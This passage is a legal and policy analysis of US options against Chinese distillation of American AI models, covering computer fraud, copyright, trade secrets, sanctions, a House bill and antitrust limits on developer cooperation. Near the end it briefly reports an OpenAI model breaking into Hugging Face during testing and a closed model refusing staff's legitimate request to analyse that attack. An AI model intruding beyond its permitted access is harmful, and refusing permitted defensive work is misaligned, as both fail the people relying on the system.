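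The developer has a much stronger case once it has banned the company. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the appeals court in San Francisco held that a business violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it in a letter to stop. The business had also switched internet addresses to get around a block. Developers that want to use this law should therefore ban accounts as soon as they detect distillation, tell the company behind them to stay away, and record every attempt to return. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes proxy services that replaced banned accounts within hours, which would be good evidence that the ban was understood.

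A civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act usually requires a loss of at least $5,000 in one year. Staff time spent investigating the accounts used to copy the model would easily exceed that. But in *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court tied what counts as loss under the act to technological harm, such as damaged files, so the American developer probably could not recover the value of what the foreign company's model learned. Even if it won, it might recover little more than the cost of its investigation.

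Federal prosecutors could also charge the company with wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by lying about something important. The false names were important because the developer would have refused service if it had known who was asking. Paying for the answers would not protect the company, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that someone who obtains property by lying can be guilty of fraud even without meaning to cause the victim a financial loss.

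A wire fraud charge would be weakest on whether the company obtained property. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court accepted that a business's confidential information is property, but a model's ordinary answers are not confidential. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Court held that depriving someone of information needed to make a business decision does not count as depriving them of property. Prosecutors would do better to argue that the company obtained computing time, which developers sell and have too little of. The Supreme Court has not decided whether computing time is property under the statute.

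Individuals face up to 20 years in prison for wire fraud, but developers cannot sue under the wire fraud statute. According to Just Security, computer fraud charges are a more direct fit than trade secret charges, but both would be hard to enforce against people in China. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, though people under indictment can still be arrested if they travel to a country that will extradite them. Belgium arrested the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun in 2018 and sent him to the United States, where a jury convicted him of economic espionage in 2021.

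### Copyright in machine-made text

Copyright would give the developer the most useful remedy. A copyright owner can send a takedown notice to American websites, which usually remove the material quickly to avoid liability. But the developer would first need a copyright that the company had infringed.

American copyright protects only what humans create. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a machine cannot be an author. A customer who heavily edits a model's answer may have a copyright in the result, but the developer would not. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* notes that providers also usually transfer any rights in outputs to their users. Copyright can protect the developer's software, which people wrote, but distillation does not copy it. Patents do not help much either, because the developer would have to show that the new model's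 internal design fell within its patent claims, and similar behaviour would not be enough to show that.

Even if the American developer had a copyright, the foreign company could argue that training a model is fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. American developers rely on the same exception when they train on other people's books, articles and websites. Harvard Law School's *DeepSeek, ChatGPT, and the global fight for technological supremacy* notes that a company that distills OpenAI's models could use OpenAI's own justification against OpenAI.

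### The ROSS ruling and the developers' consistency

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, issued the first American appellate ruling on fair use in AI training, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. The case predates the dispute over distillation, but its facts are similar. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the tool (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Each memo contained a legal question and several passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by its editors.

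The court held that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that ROSS had not made fair use of them. ROSS argued that its use was new because its tool never showed users a headnote. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the court looked at the final product instead. Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying". ROSS also meant its product to replace Westlaw.

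If copyright did protect the answers, the Chinese company would do badly under this reasoning. It used a general-purpose model's answers to build a competing general-purpose model. It could have paid experts to write the training data, but copying was cheaper. Its fake accounts would also count against it. Brinsa notes that ROSS tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's credentials after learning that this broke the terms, and that the court held this conduct against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters. The company's best reply would be that copyright does not protect the ideas and methods its model learned from the answers.

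American developers who use the ruling's reasoning to condemn distillation would have to give up the argument that training is always fair use. A chatbot that learned from a news archive and answers questions about the news competes with the archive, much as ROSS competed with Westlaw. Developers could still consistently defend some of their own training. For example, a chatbot that learned English from novels and writes computer code does not compete with novelists in the same way.

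The district court's 2025 ruling, which the Third Circuit affirmed, would cost developers more. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the judge counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used that data to train its own tools. Publishers could use this reasoning against any developer that trained on their work without a licence, even if its product did not compete with theirs.

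Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends to generative AI, which writes new text. ROSS's tool only retrieved passages, and Thomson Reuters itself told the court that "this is not a generative AI case", according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that the ruling should worry generative AI defendants, in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling's treatment of fair use and of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. Other appeals courts do not have to follow the Third Circuit.

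Developers can avoid most of this problem by objecting to a rival's use of false accounts instead of its training on their models' outputs. Sokhansanj recommends this approach, partly because frontier models learned from other people's writing, open-source software and published research. A developer can consistently argue that anyone may learn from public material but nobody may lie to get past an access check. However, many websites' terms forbid scraping, and a developer that ignored those terms would be in a poor position to complain about a rival that ignored the developer's terms.

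### Keeping products out of the country

Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 lets the US International Trade Commission ban imports connected with unfair competition. In a trade secret case, the American developer would have to show that the foreign company misappropriated a secret, that goods made with it are entering the country, and that these imports threaten substantial injury to an American industry. The customs service enforces the ban at the border, so the ban works even against a company with no American assets.

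The law can also apply to misconduct that took place entirely abroad. In *TianRui v. International Trade Commission* (2011), the federal appeals court that hears such cases upheld a ban on importing a Chinese manufacturer's railway wheels. The manufacturer had hired employees in China who knew an American company's secret process.

The commission would find it harder to block a model than a wheel, because it has power over "articles", which the same court held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) to mean physical things. That case concerned digital models of teeth that a company in Pakistan had sent to Texas over the internet, so the commission cannot ban a download of model weights. It could ban phones, robots or servers that arrive with the model installed, but the American owner of a robot imported without the model could then download it. The American developer would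 also need to prove that distillation took a trade secret, which is the weakest part of its case.

### If the company had stolen the weights

Trade secret law fits the theft of a model's weights, whether by hacking or by bribing an employee, much better than it fits distillation. Closed developers keep their weights off public systems and limit who can access them. The weights are valuable because rivals don't have them, and nobody obtains them through normal use of the product. Copying is also easier to prove, because an expert can compare two sets of weights number by number. With distillation, an expert can show only that two models behave alike, which might have other causes.

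| Claim | A million answers through false accounts | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Strong if the company or its agent accepted the terms | Strong against an employee who promised secrecy; none against an outside hacker |
| Trade secret | Weak for ordinary answers, better for hidden reasoning | Strong |
| Computer fraud | Uncertain at first, strong after a ban | Strong for a break-in; weaker for an employee who was allowed to open the files |
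| Wire fraud | Plausible, if computing time is property | Plausible if the thief lied to get the weights, since confidential information is property |
| Copyright | Almost none | Uncertain, because a training program sets the numbers |
| Section 337 | Weak, and limited to physical goods | Stronger, but still limited to physical goods |

Prosecutors have won a similar case. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while working with Chinese companies. Ding lived in California, so the authorities could arrest him.

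A plaintiff still has to connect the secret to the defendant. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* contrasts two suits against OpenAI in the same California court. In June 2026 the judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit without letting it amend its complaint. Apple's suit, filed in July, looked more likely to survive. If developers struggle to plead such claims against another American company, they will find it harder when the evidence is in China.

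### What a judgment is worth

If the developer sues the Chinese company anyway, it can ask a federal court to take jurisdiction based on the company's dealings with American servers. The developer normally has to deliver the court papers through the Chinese authorities, which can take a year or more. If the company then ignores the case, the court can enter a default judgment without a trial.

If the company does defend itself, the developer will want the company's training records to prove that it trained its model on the answers. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. An American judge can penalise the company for withholding the records, for example by letting the jury infer that they would have hurt its case, but cannot order a search of its offices in China.

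The amount of the award is also uncertain. A company that copies a model gains mostly by saving the cost of its own data and research. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the appeals court in New York overturned an award of about $285 million based on avoided development costs, because the owner's secrets had kept their value. A developer whose model has been distilled can likewise still use and sell it. Motorola could claim Hytera's profits on its radios, but a company that gives its weights away may have made little profit for the developer to claim.

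Collecting the money would be harder still. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts sometimes enforce American judgments anyway, starting with a California judgment in a business dispute that a Wuhan court accepted in 2017. But when China's Supreme People's Court relaxed its guidance to lower courts a few years later, it excluded intellectual property and unfair competition cases. It also allowed courts to refuse any part of an award that greatly exceeds the actual loss. A contract judgment for a modest sum would therefore have a better chance than a large trade secret judgment with punitive damages.

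Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad than court judgments, because China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards with few exceptions. A developer could put an arbitration clause in its terms, but it would still have to show that the Chinese company, and not just the reseller, had agreed to arbitrate.

Most leading Chinese developers are easier to reach than the one in this example. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and sells cloud services in the United States. MiniMax and Zhipu listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Hong Kong courts can enforce foreign money judgments against companies that agreed to the foreign court's jurisdiction. A company that wants American customers also risks losing sales if it defies a US court. In 2024 a judge in Chicago used Hytera's global business as leverage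 to make it drop a related lawsuit in China, temporarily barring it from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world and fining it $1 million a day.

None of this removes the published model from other people's computers. A court can order the company to take the weights down, and the order can also bind people who knowingly help the company, but it does not normally bind strangers who downloaded the model for their own use. The most promising targets would be American cloud companies that sell access to Chinese open-weight models, since they have assets and obey American courts. But they neither accepted the developer's terms nor opened false accounts, so the developer could not use its contract or computer fraud claims against them. It would need to claim trade secret theft or copyright infringement, the two claims it is least likely to win. If the weights were stolen, the developer could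 warn the cloud companies that the model contained its trade secrets and sue any that kept running it, at least until the weights had spread so widely that they were no longer secret.

The developer could also sue in China. Since October 2025, China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has forbidden businesses to use fraud or get around technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. As written, that ban fits the false accounts better than American trade secret law does, and a Chinese court could seize the copying company's assets. It is unclear whether a court would do so for an American developer that refuses to serve China.

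## Blacklists, sanctions and limits on Chinese models

The US government can penalise a Chinese developer without first proving a case in court. It can forbid Americans to supply the company, invest in it or pay it, and enforce those bans against suppliers and banks within its reach. Congress, federal agencies and states can also restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States. Depriving a Chinese developer of chips or money may help preserve the American lead, but restricting the use of its models mostly protects American developers' sales, because the Chinese company keeps nearly everything it needs to build the next model.

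### Penalties on the developer

The government has five main penalties, running roughly from the mildest to the harshest:

| Penalty | Who decides | Finding needed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public attribution | Any agency | None in law | Harms the company's reputation and may prepare the way for other penalties |
| Investment limits | Treasury | The company trains large models, or works in China's defence or surveillance sector | Cuts off American capital |
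| Entity List | A committee of several departments | Reasonable cause to believe it threatens US security or foreign policy | Cuts off American goods, software and technology |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 | The President, through the State Department | It knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant trade secret theft | At least five penalties from a list of twelve |
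| Blocking sanctions | The President and Treasury | A national emergency, and conduct that the President's order describes | Freezes its American assets and bans nearly all dealings with Americans |

Since January 2025, Treasury has forbidden many American investments in Chinese companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the upper limit Anthropic gave for training most of its 2026 models. Treasury does not have to show that the company did anything wrong. The ban exempts publicly traded shares, so Americans can still buy MiniMax's stock in Hong Kong. Treasury could stop that by adding MiniMax to a separate list of companies in China's military-industrial complex. Just Security suggests that the Chinese army's purchases of commercial AI could justify such listings.

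The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The restriction usually covers everything subject to American export rules, not just advanced chips, and officials usually presume that a licence application should be refused. Listing does not stop Americans from buying a listed organisation's products or downloading its models.

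The government needs little evidence to list a company. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The department cited a "significant risk" that they would divert chips, without finding that they had done so. The Business Times reported that one of them, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba. Listing a supplier may hurt a Chinese developer more than publicly accusing the developer does.

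A listed company can keep buying through a subsidiary under another name, and some have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. The Commerce Department wrote a rule extending each listing to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Limits on access to American models have a similar gap. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI and Google had served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which restricts the Pentagon's own purchases but doesn't stop American companies from selling to them.

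The 2022 act requires the President to impose penalties once the government identifies significant trade secret theft that threatens American security or the economy, unless a waiver is in the national interest. In October 2026 the State Department used the act against five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January. They were Ding's start-up Shanghai Zhisuan, the incubator MiraclePlus, which had invested in Zhisuan, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a notice on a sanctions-tracking website, shows that the penalties on one fund include frozen property and limits on American bank loans. Americans also may not buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*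 (2026).

The sanctions came even though the criminal case had weakened. After the verdict, a judge dismissed the economic espionage charges and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The case shows that the 2022 act can be used against investors who profit from a theft, but it is a poor precedent for distillation because Ding took confidential files and most distillers do not. Just Security therefore advises against starting with the act.

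Blocking sanctions avoid that problem, because the President can define the forbidden conduct without mentioning trade secrets. They also cover companies that are at least half owned by blocked ones. If blocked, Moonshot would lose American customers, cloud services and most dollar payments. Blocking Alibaba would disrupt Americans far more, because they own its shares and trade through its websites.

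### The April 2026 memorandum and what followed

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of government departments. Asia Times quotes Kratsios, who accused foreign campaigns of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". The memorandum committed the administration to sharing information about the campaigns with American developers, helping them coordinate, and developing good defensive practices with them. Its only commitment on penalties was to "explore a range of measures".

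IAPS objected that the memorandum did not mention how chips and overseas compute help distillers use the answers they collect, or specify which penalties the government would impose. The remote access rule has since addressed overseas compute, but it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil American models.

The next day, the State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). In June, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft".

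As of early December 2026, however, the government does not appear to have penalised any company for distillation. The October sanctions concerned stolen files, and the November listings concerned chips. Of the six developers that American security agencies accused in September, three have had trouble with government lists for other reasons:

- **Z.AI** has been on the Entity List since January 2025, for helping to modernise China's military.
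- **DeepSeek** won the interagency committee's approval for listing in 2025, along with the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that the administration had not acted on the decision, to avoid friction with Beijing.
- **Alibaba** is on the Pentagon's list of military companies.

The government does not seem to have put Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun on any of these lists.

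Z.AI's record suggests that being on the Entity List does little by itself to stop a company's progress. Seventeen months after its listing, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, which came within about four months of the best American models on some of AISI's hacking tests. The company might have done better without the listing.

A listing would also take less away from DeepSeek or Moonshot than it would have two years ago, because chip controls now restrict their large overseas clusters too. Beyond what those controls already restrict, the companies would mainly lose H200 chips and ordinary American equipment and software.

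### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the House on 15 April as H.R. 8283. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The queries must also meet one of these conditions:

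1. They get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. They use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
3. They break terms that specifically forbid using the model to develop another one.

The third condition covers a customer who uses a real name and pays the full price. The bill sets no minimum number of queries, so a small breach of a developer's terms could count as an attack. Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, focus on particular skills, or timing relative to another model's development. Training with the owner's permission and distilling an open-weight model are exempt.

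The bill mainly targets companies based in China, Russia and other designated countries, but its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign company that carries out an extraction attack. A French start-up that broke OpenAI's terms could therefore face the same penalties as Moonshot.

The government would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the foreign resellers that supply them with accounts. It would publish the attackers' names online and report to Congress by day 210, then update the report every year for three years. The interagency committee would vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, and the President could impose blocking sanctions on them.

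The bill's timetable, as introduced, is flawed. The committee must hold the Entity List vote by day 210, but the vote covers only attacks that take place after the first assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the first vote would cover just 30 days of conduct. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 could still lead to blocking sanctions, or to a listing under existing powers. The bill also would not have resolved the delay over DeepSeek, because the committee had already voted to list it.

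The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the bill as a way to close a loophole in chip controls. Just Security values the reports more, because they could show how much each company depends on distillation. It also defends letting the President choose whether to impose sanctions, because that choice gives the United States something to bargain with.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and create work for about five full-time employees. The office expects the bill to affect "very few additional people and entities", which suggests the programme would be small compared with the threat its supporters describe.

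The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April, after moving the main responsibility for the assessment from the State Department to the Commerce Department. IAPS proposed further amendments:

- The assessment would examine legal barriers that stop companies from sharing information about misuse.
- Agencies could share companies' confidential reports with one another.
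- Federal agencies could not use models from entities of concern, except for research and national security.
- The law would treat identified attackers as connected to trade secret theft, which would make it easier to use the 2022 act against them.
- The government would update its assessment at least once a year for five years instead of three.

The ban on agency use is broader than IAPS's reason for it, which is that these companies rely on extraction attacks. Every company headquartered in China is an entity of concern under the bill, so the ban would cover Chinese models whose developers have never distilled an American model.

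H.R. 8283 had not become law by early December. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it is not among the three export measures reportedly in the final version. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill that would provide for federal guidance on distillation and meetings with industry about cyber defence (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

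### Restricting Chinese models in the United States

Governments can most easily restrict their own purchases. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Defense Department and its contractors from using AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, or by companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban for purposes such as research and testing, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices in early 2025.

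The Commerce Department can go further and restrict private sales. Under a 2019 executive order, it may block transactions that involve information technology from "foreign adversaries", including China, and pose an unacceptable security risk. In 2024 it used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and later from updating copies already in use. Customers who kept the software faced no penalty.

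States have less freedom to restrict private use, because foreign policy belongs to the federal government. A federal judge blocked Montana's statewide TikTok ban in 2023, partly for this reason and partly on free speech grounds.

These restrictions can protect data, especially when an app sends users' questions to servers in China. They do little to preserve the American lead in AI. A Chinese developer that loses American customers has somewhat less revenue for research, but it keeps its chips, staff and whatever it has learned from American models. The restrictions also reduce the price competition that American developers face.

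### A model that start-ups have already downloaded

Suppose an American start-up downloaded Kimi K3 in July 2026, adapted it, and now runs it on rented American servers. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would not affect the start-up, because the list restricts what Americans send to Moonshot. A federal procurement ban would affect it only if it wanted government contracts.

Blocking sanctions would bar the start-up from paying Moonshot, which could be a serious problem for a business that resells access to K3 under a separate agreement with Moonshot. It is less clear whether the start-up could keep using a free copy, because that depends on whether Moonshot still has a property interest in it. Treasury could settle the question by issuing a general licence, a public permission that anyone may rely on. It issued one alongside the October sanctions, according to OFAC's *Protecting American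 Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026).

The Commerce Department could order American cloud companies and websites to stop offering K3, much as it stopped Kaspersky's sales. This would make the model harder to find and more expensive to run, but it would not remove private copies. If a user altered and renamed a copy, officials would have to examine its weights to recognise it. Companies in other countries could keep using K3 and might undercut American competitors that had switched to costlier models.

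American companies would therefore bear much of the burden. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that 179 AI companies urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic, which did not join, opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but wants the government to act against Chinese distillation.

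Chinese models can also be useful for security. After an OpenAI model broke into the AI website Hugging Face during testing, the site's staff asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but it refused because the request looked like hacking. The staff instead used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Z.AI was already on the Entity List, but the listing did not prevent this.

A ban on downloading or sharing a model would also raise a free speech objection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office for foreign communist publications before it would deliver them. Americans can therefore have a right to receive material from abroad even if its foreign author has no rights under the US Constitution. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.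 It is less clear that it protects model weights, because no person writes them or reads them to learn what they express.

The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court relied on the risk that China could obtain data about 170 million American users. That reasoning fits DeepSeek's app better than it fits a model running on a start-up's own servers, which does not have to send any data to China.

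Congress has also forbidden the President to use emergency powers to restrict imports of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. Two federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. The Commerce Department's power over foreign technology rests on the same emergency law. A start-up could argue that published weights are informational materials, and the government could reply that they are a working product. A ban on paying Moonshot would probably survive such a challenge more easily than a ban on sharing the weights.

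### Whether to penalise distillers

Just Security argues that Chinese companies gain a great deal from distillation and risk almost nothing, and it proposes penalties that increase in phases. The government would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. If the distillation campaigns continued, a new emergency order would bar American cloud companies from renting these companies computing power for training, and would sanction the people and proxy services involved. Full blocking sanctions would come last. At each phase, Washington would state what the companies had to do to get relief, such as dismantling their false accounts.

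The threat of a penalty deters distillation only if a company has something to lose and expects the penalty to be imposed. Z.AI is already on the Entity List, so threatening to list it again will not change its behaviour. DeepSeek has seen the administration set aside an approved listing for the sake of relations with Beijing, and may reasonably expect it to do the same with a distillation penalty.

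Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants sanctions for "industrial-scale fraud", but not for distillation itself. Any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, so a general ban would be unenforceable. It would also protect two or three leading developers but harm every other American company that builds on their work. Fedasiuk expects that stopping this fraud would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

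Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, also wants to target false accounts but is more doubtful about sanctions, which may work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to prevent distillation. Sokhansanj would first have CAISI test whether distillation adds dangerous capabilities or removes safeguards, and whether open-weight models already offer the same help.

Just Security's article against a ban goes further and calls it "a clear abuse" to use national security powers to enforce a company's intellectual property. It recommends taking such complaints to the International Trade Commission, although the commission cannot block downloads. The article mainly proposes requiring the same safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, American and Chinese, before they enter the market. China already screens models before public release, mainly for their political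 content, so it could hardly object in principle to testing. The tests would not cover copies that people already have, but they would address dangerous models whether or not distillation had produced them.

Sanctions on the proxy services are the easiest to justify on this evidence. The services sell the false accounts, American developers have records of what those accounts did, and few legitimate American businesses depend on the services. New services would replace some of those sanctioned, so the government would have to keep updating its list. Blocking a Chinese developer needs a stronger case, because it would also burden American users of its models.

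### China's objections and retaliation

China's Commerce Ministry argues that the accusations lack a factual or legal basis. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), the ministry called the threatened sanctions "AI hegemony" and a double standard, saying that American companies also distil Chinese models. It added that some Chinese models came out at about the same time as leading American ones. That timing does not rule out copying from older American models.

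Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Chinese officials also accuse Washington of stretching national security to hold back competitors. After the October sanctions, Beijing promised "necessary measures" without saying what they would be. One option is China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which lets Chinese companies sue businesses that carry out foreign sanctions against them. A multinational could then face penalties in the United States for dealing with a blocked developer and a lawsuit in China for refusing to.

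China has already retaliated against milder steps. In June 2026, after Washington expanded the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names them. Most make drones or other defence equipment, but MP Materials and USA Rare Earth are trying to build an American supply of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. Just Security expects China to respond to harsher AI sanctions with wider limits on critical minerals, because American AI developers sell too little in China to be useful targets. Sanctions meant to protect those developers could therefore hurt American manufacturers.

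## What antitrust law lets AI developers do together now

American developers, and not only the government, can act against distillers. A distiller often spreads its queries over several companies, so the developers could pool what they know. CNAS gives the example of a distiller that reaches OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon at once, so that each company sees only part of the campaign. Current antitrust law forbids some agreements between competitors such as these. It probably allows most of the cooperation they need to catch false accounts, but probably not a private agreement to delay a model.

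### What makes an agreement illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, because a seller who promises goods to one buyer cannot sell them to another. Courts therefore apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

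Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement, which can be unwritten or public. Anthropic may therefore hold back a model for a year, and OpenAI may independently decide to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour.

Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, or *per se*, because they nearly always harm customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) puts agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output in this category. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must then show that the defendants have market power, meaning enough control of the market to raise prices or hold back quality or innovation, and that the agreement harms or threatens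 to harm competition. The defendants can reply that it helps competition more than it hurts. *Antitrust Law's Per Se Rule* (2026), in law professor Herbert Hovenkamp's newsletter The Monopoly Problem, explains that plaintiffs in per se cases do not have to prove market power, which is among the hardest and most expensive things to prove in antitrust law.

A winning plaintiff receives three times its loss and can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies involved. If an agreed slowdown cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million, which a single developer might have to pay in full. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, which carry up to ten years in prison for individuals.

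### Why safety is a weak defence

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that judges ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, not whether competition is good for the public. It wrote that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

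AI developers would be making nearly the same argument if they agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous. Just Security concludes that public safety arguments fare badly even under the rule of reason.

Courts accept some safety rules. In *Neeld v. National Hockey League* (1979), the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld a ban on players with sight in only one eye, because the league had adopted it mainly to prevent injuries and it hardly affected competition. Developers could probably defend a shared testing method in the same way. A long joint delay would be much harder to defend, because it would greatly affect competition.

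Companies have also used safety as a pretext to shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had kept a rival plastic product out of a widely used building standard by recruiting 230 people to vote against it at a fire-safety association's meeting. They said plastic was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law.

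### Four joint acts, from safest to riskiest

| Act | Doctrine | Likely test | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing indicators of fraudulent accounts | Information exchange | Rule of reason | Low |
| Sharing a list of suspect resellers | Information exchange, possibly evidence of a boycott | Rule of reason, unless the list leads to a joint refusal | Low to moderate |
| Jointly refusing to serve a reseller | Group boycott | Either | High |
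| Jointly delaying a model | Output restriction | Probably per se | Highest |

**Sharing indicators.** CNAS proposes that companies exchange account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. By comparing hashes, two companies can tell with near certainty whether they received the same prompt, without showing each other what customers wrote. A distiller could avoid an exact match by changing a word, so the companies would also need codes that reveal near matches. None of this information concerns prices, costs or product plans, which competitors could use to avoid competing.

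Privacy law may be a bigger obstacle to sharing information than antitrust law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally lets communications providers give customers' account records to anyone except a government body, but it protects the contents of messages more strictly. Account details are therefore safer to share than prompts. CNAS considers the act's application to industry-wide sharing unsettled and wants the government to clarify it.

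A shared list of resellers would be useful to AI developers because a ban by one developer does little to a reseller that budgets for bans. CNAS reports that CloseAI, a reseller that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists the cost of getting banned among its ordinary business expenses.

Two old Supreme Court cases suggest how to draw up an information-sharing agreement. In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), lumber retailers circulated the names of wholesalers who sold directly to the public. No retailer had promised to stop buying from those wholesalers, but the Court found an illegal conspiracy because the lists were meant to make retailers stop. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers exchanged details of contractors' orders to catch those who claimed more cement than their contracts allowed.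 The Court held that companies may share information to prevent fraud.

A list of resellers that used false identities resembles the cement makers' exchange. It would look more like the lumber dealers' list if developers added resellers only for undercutting their prices. Developers should therefore record the evidence against each reseller and let each recipient decide independently how to respond.

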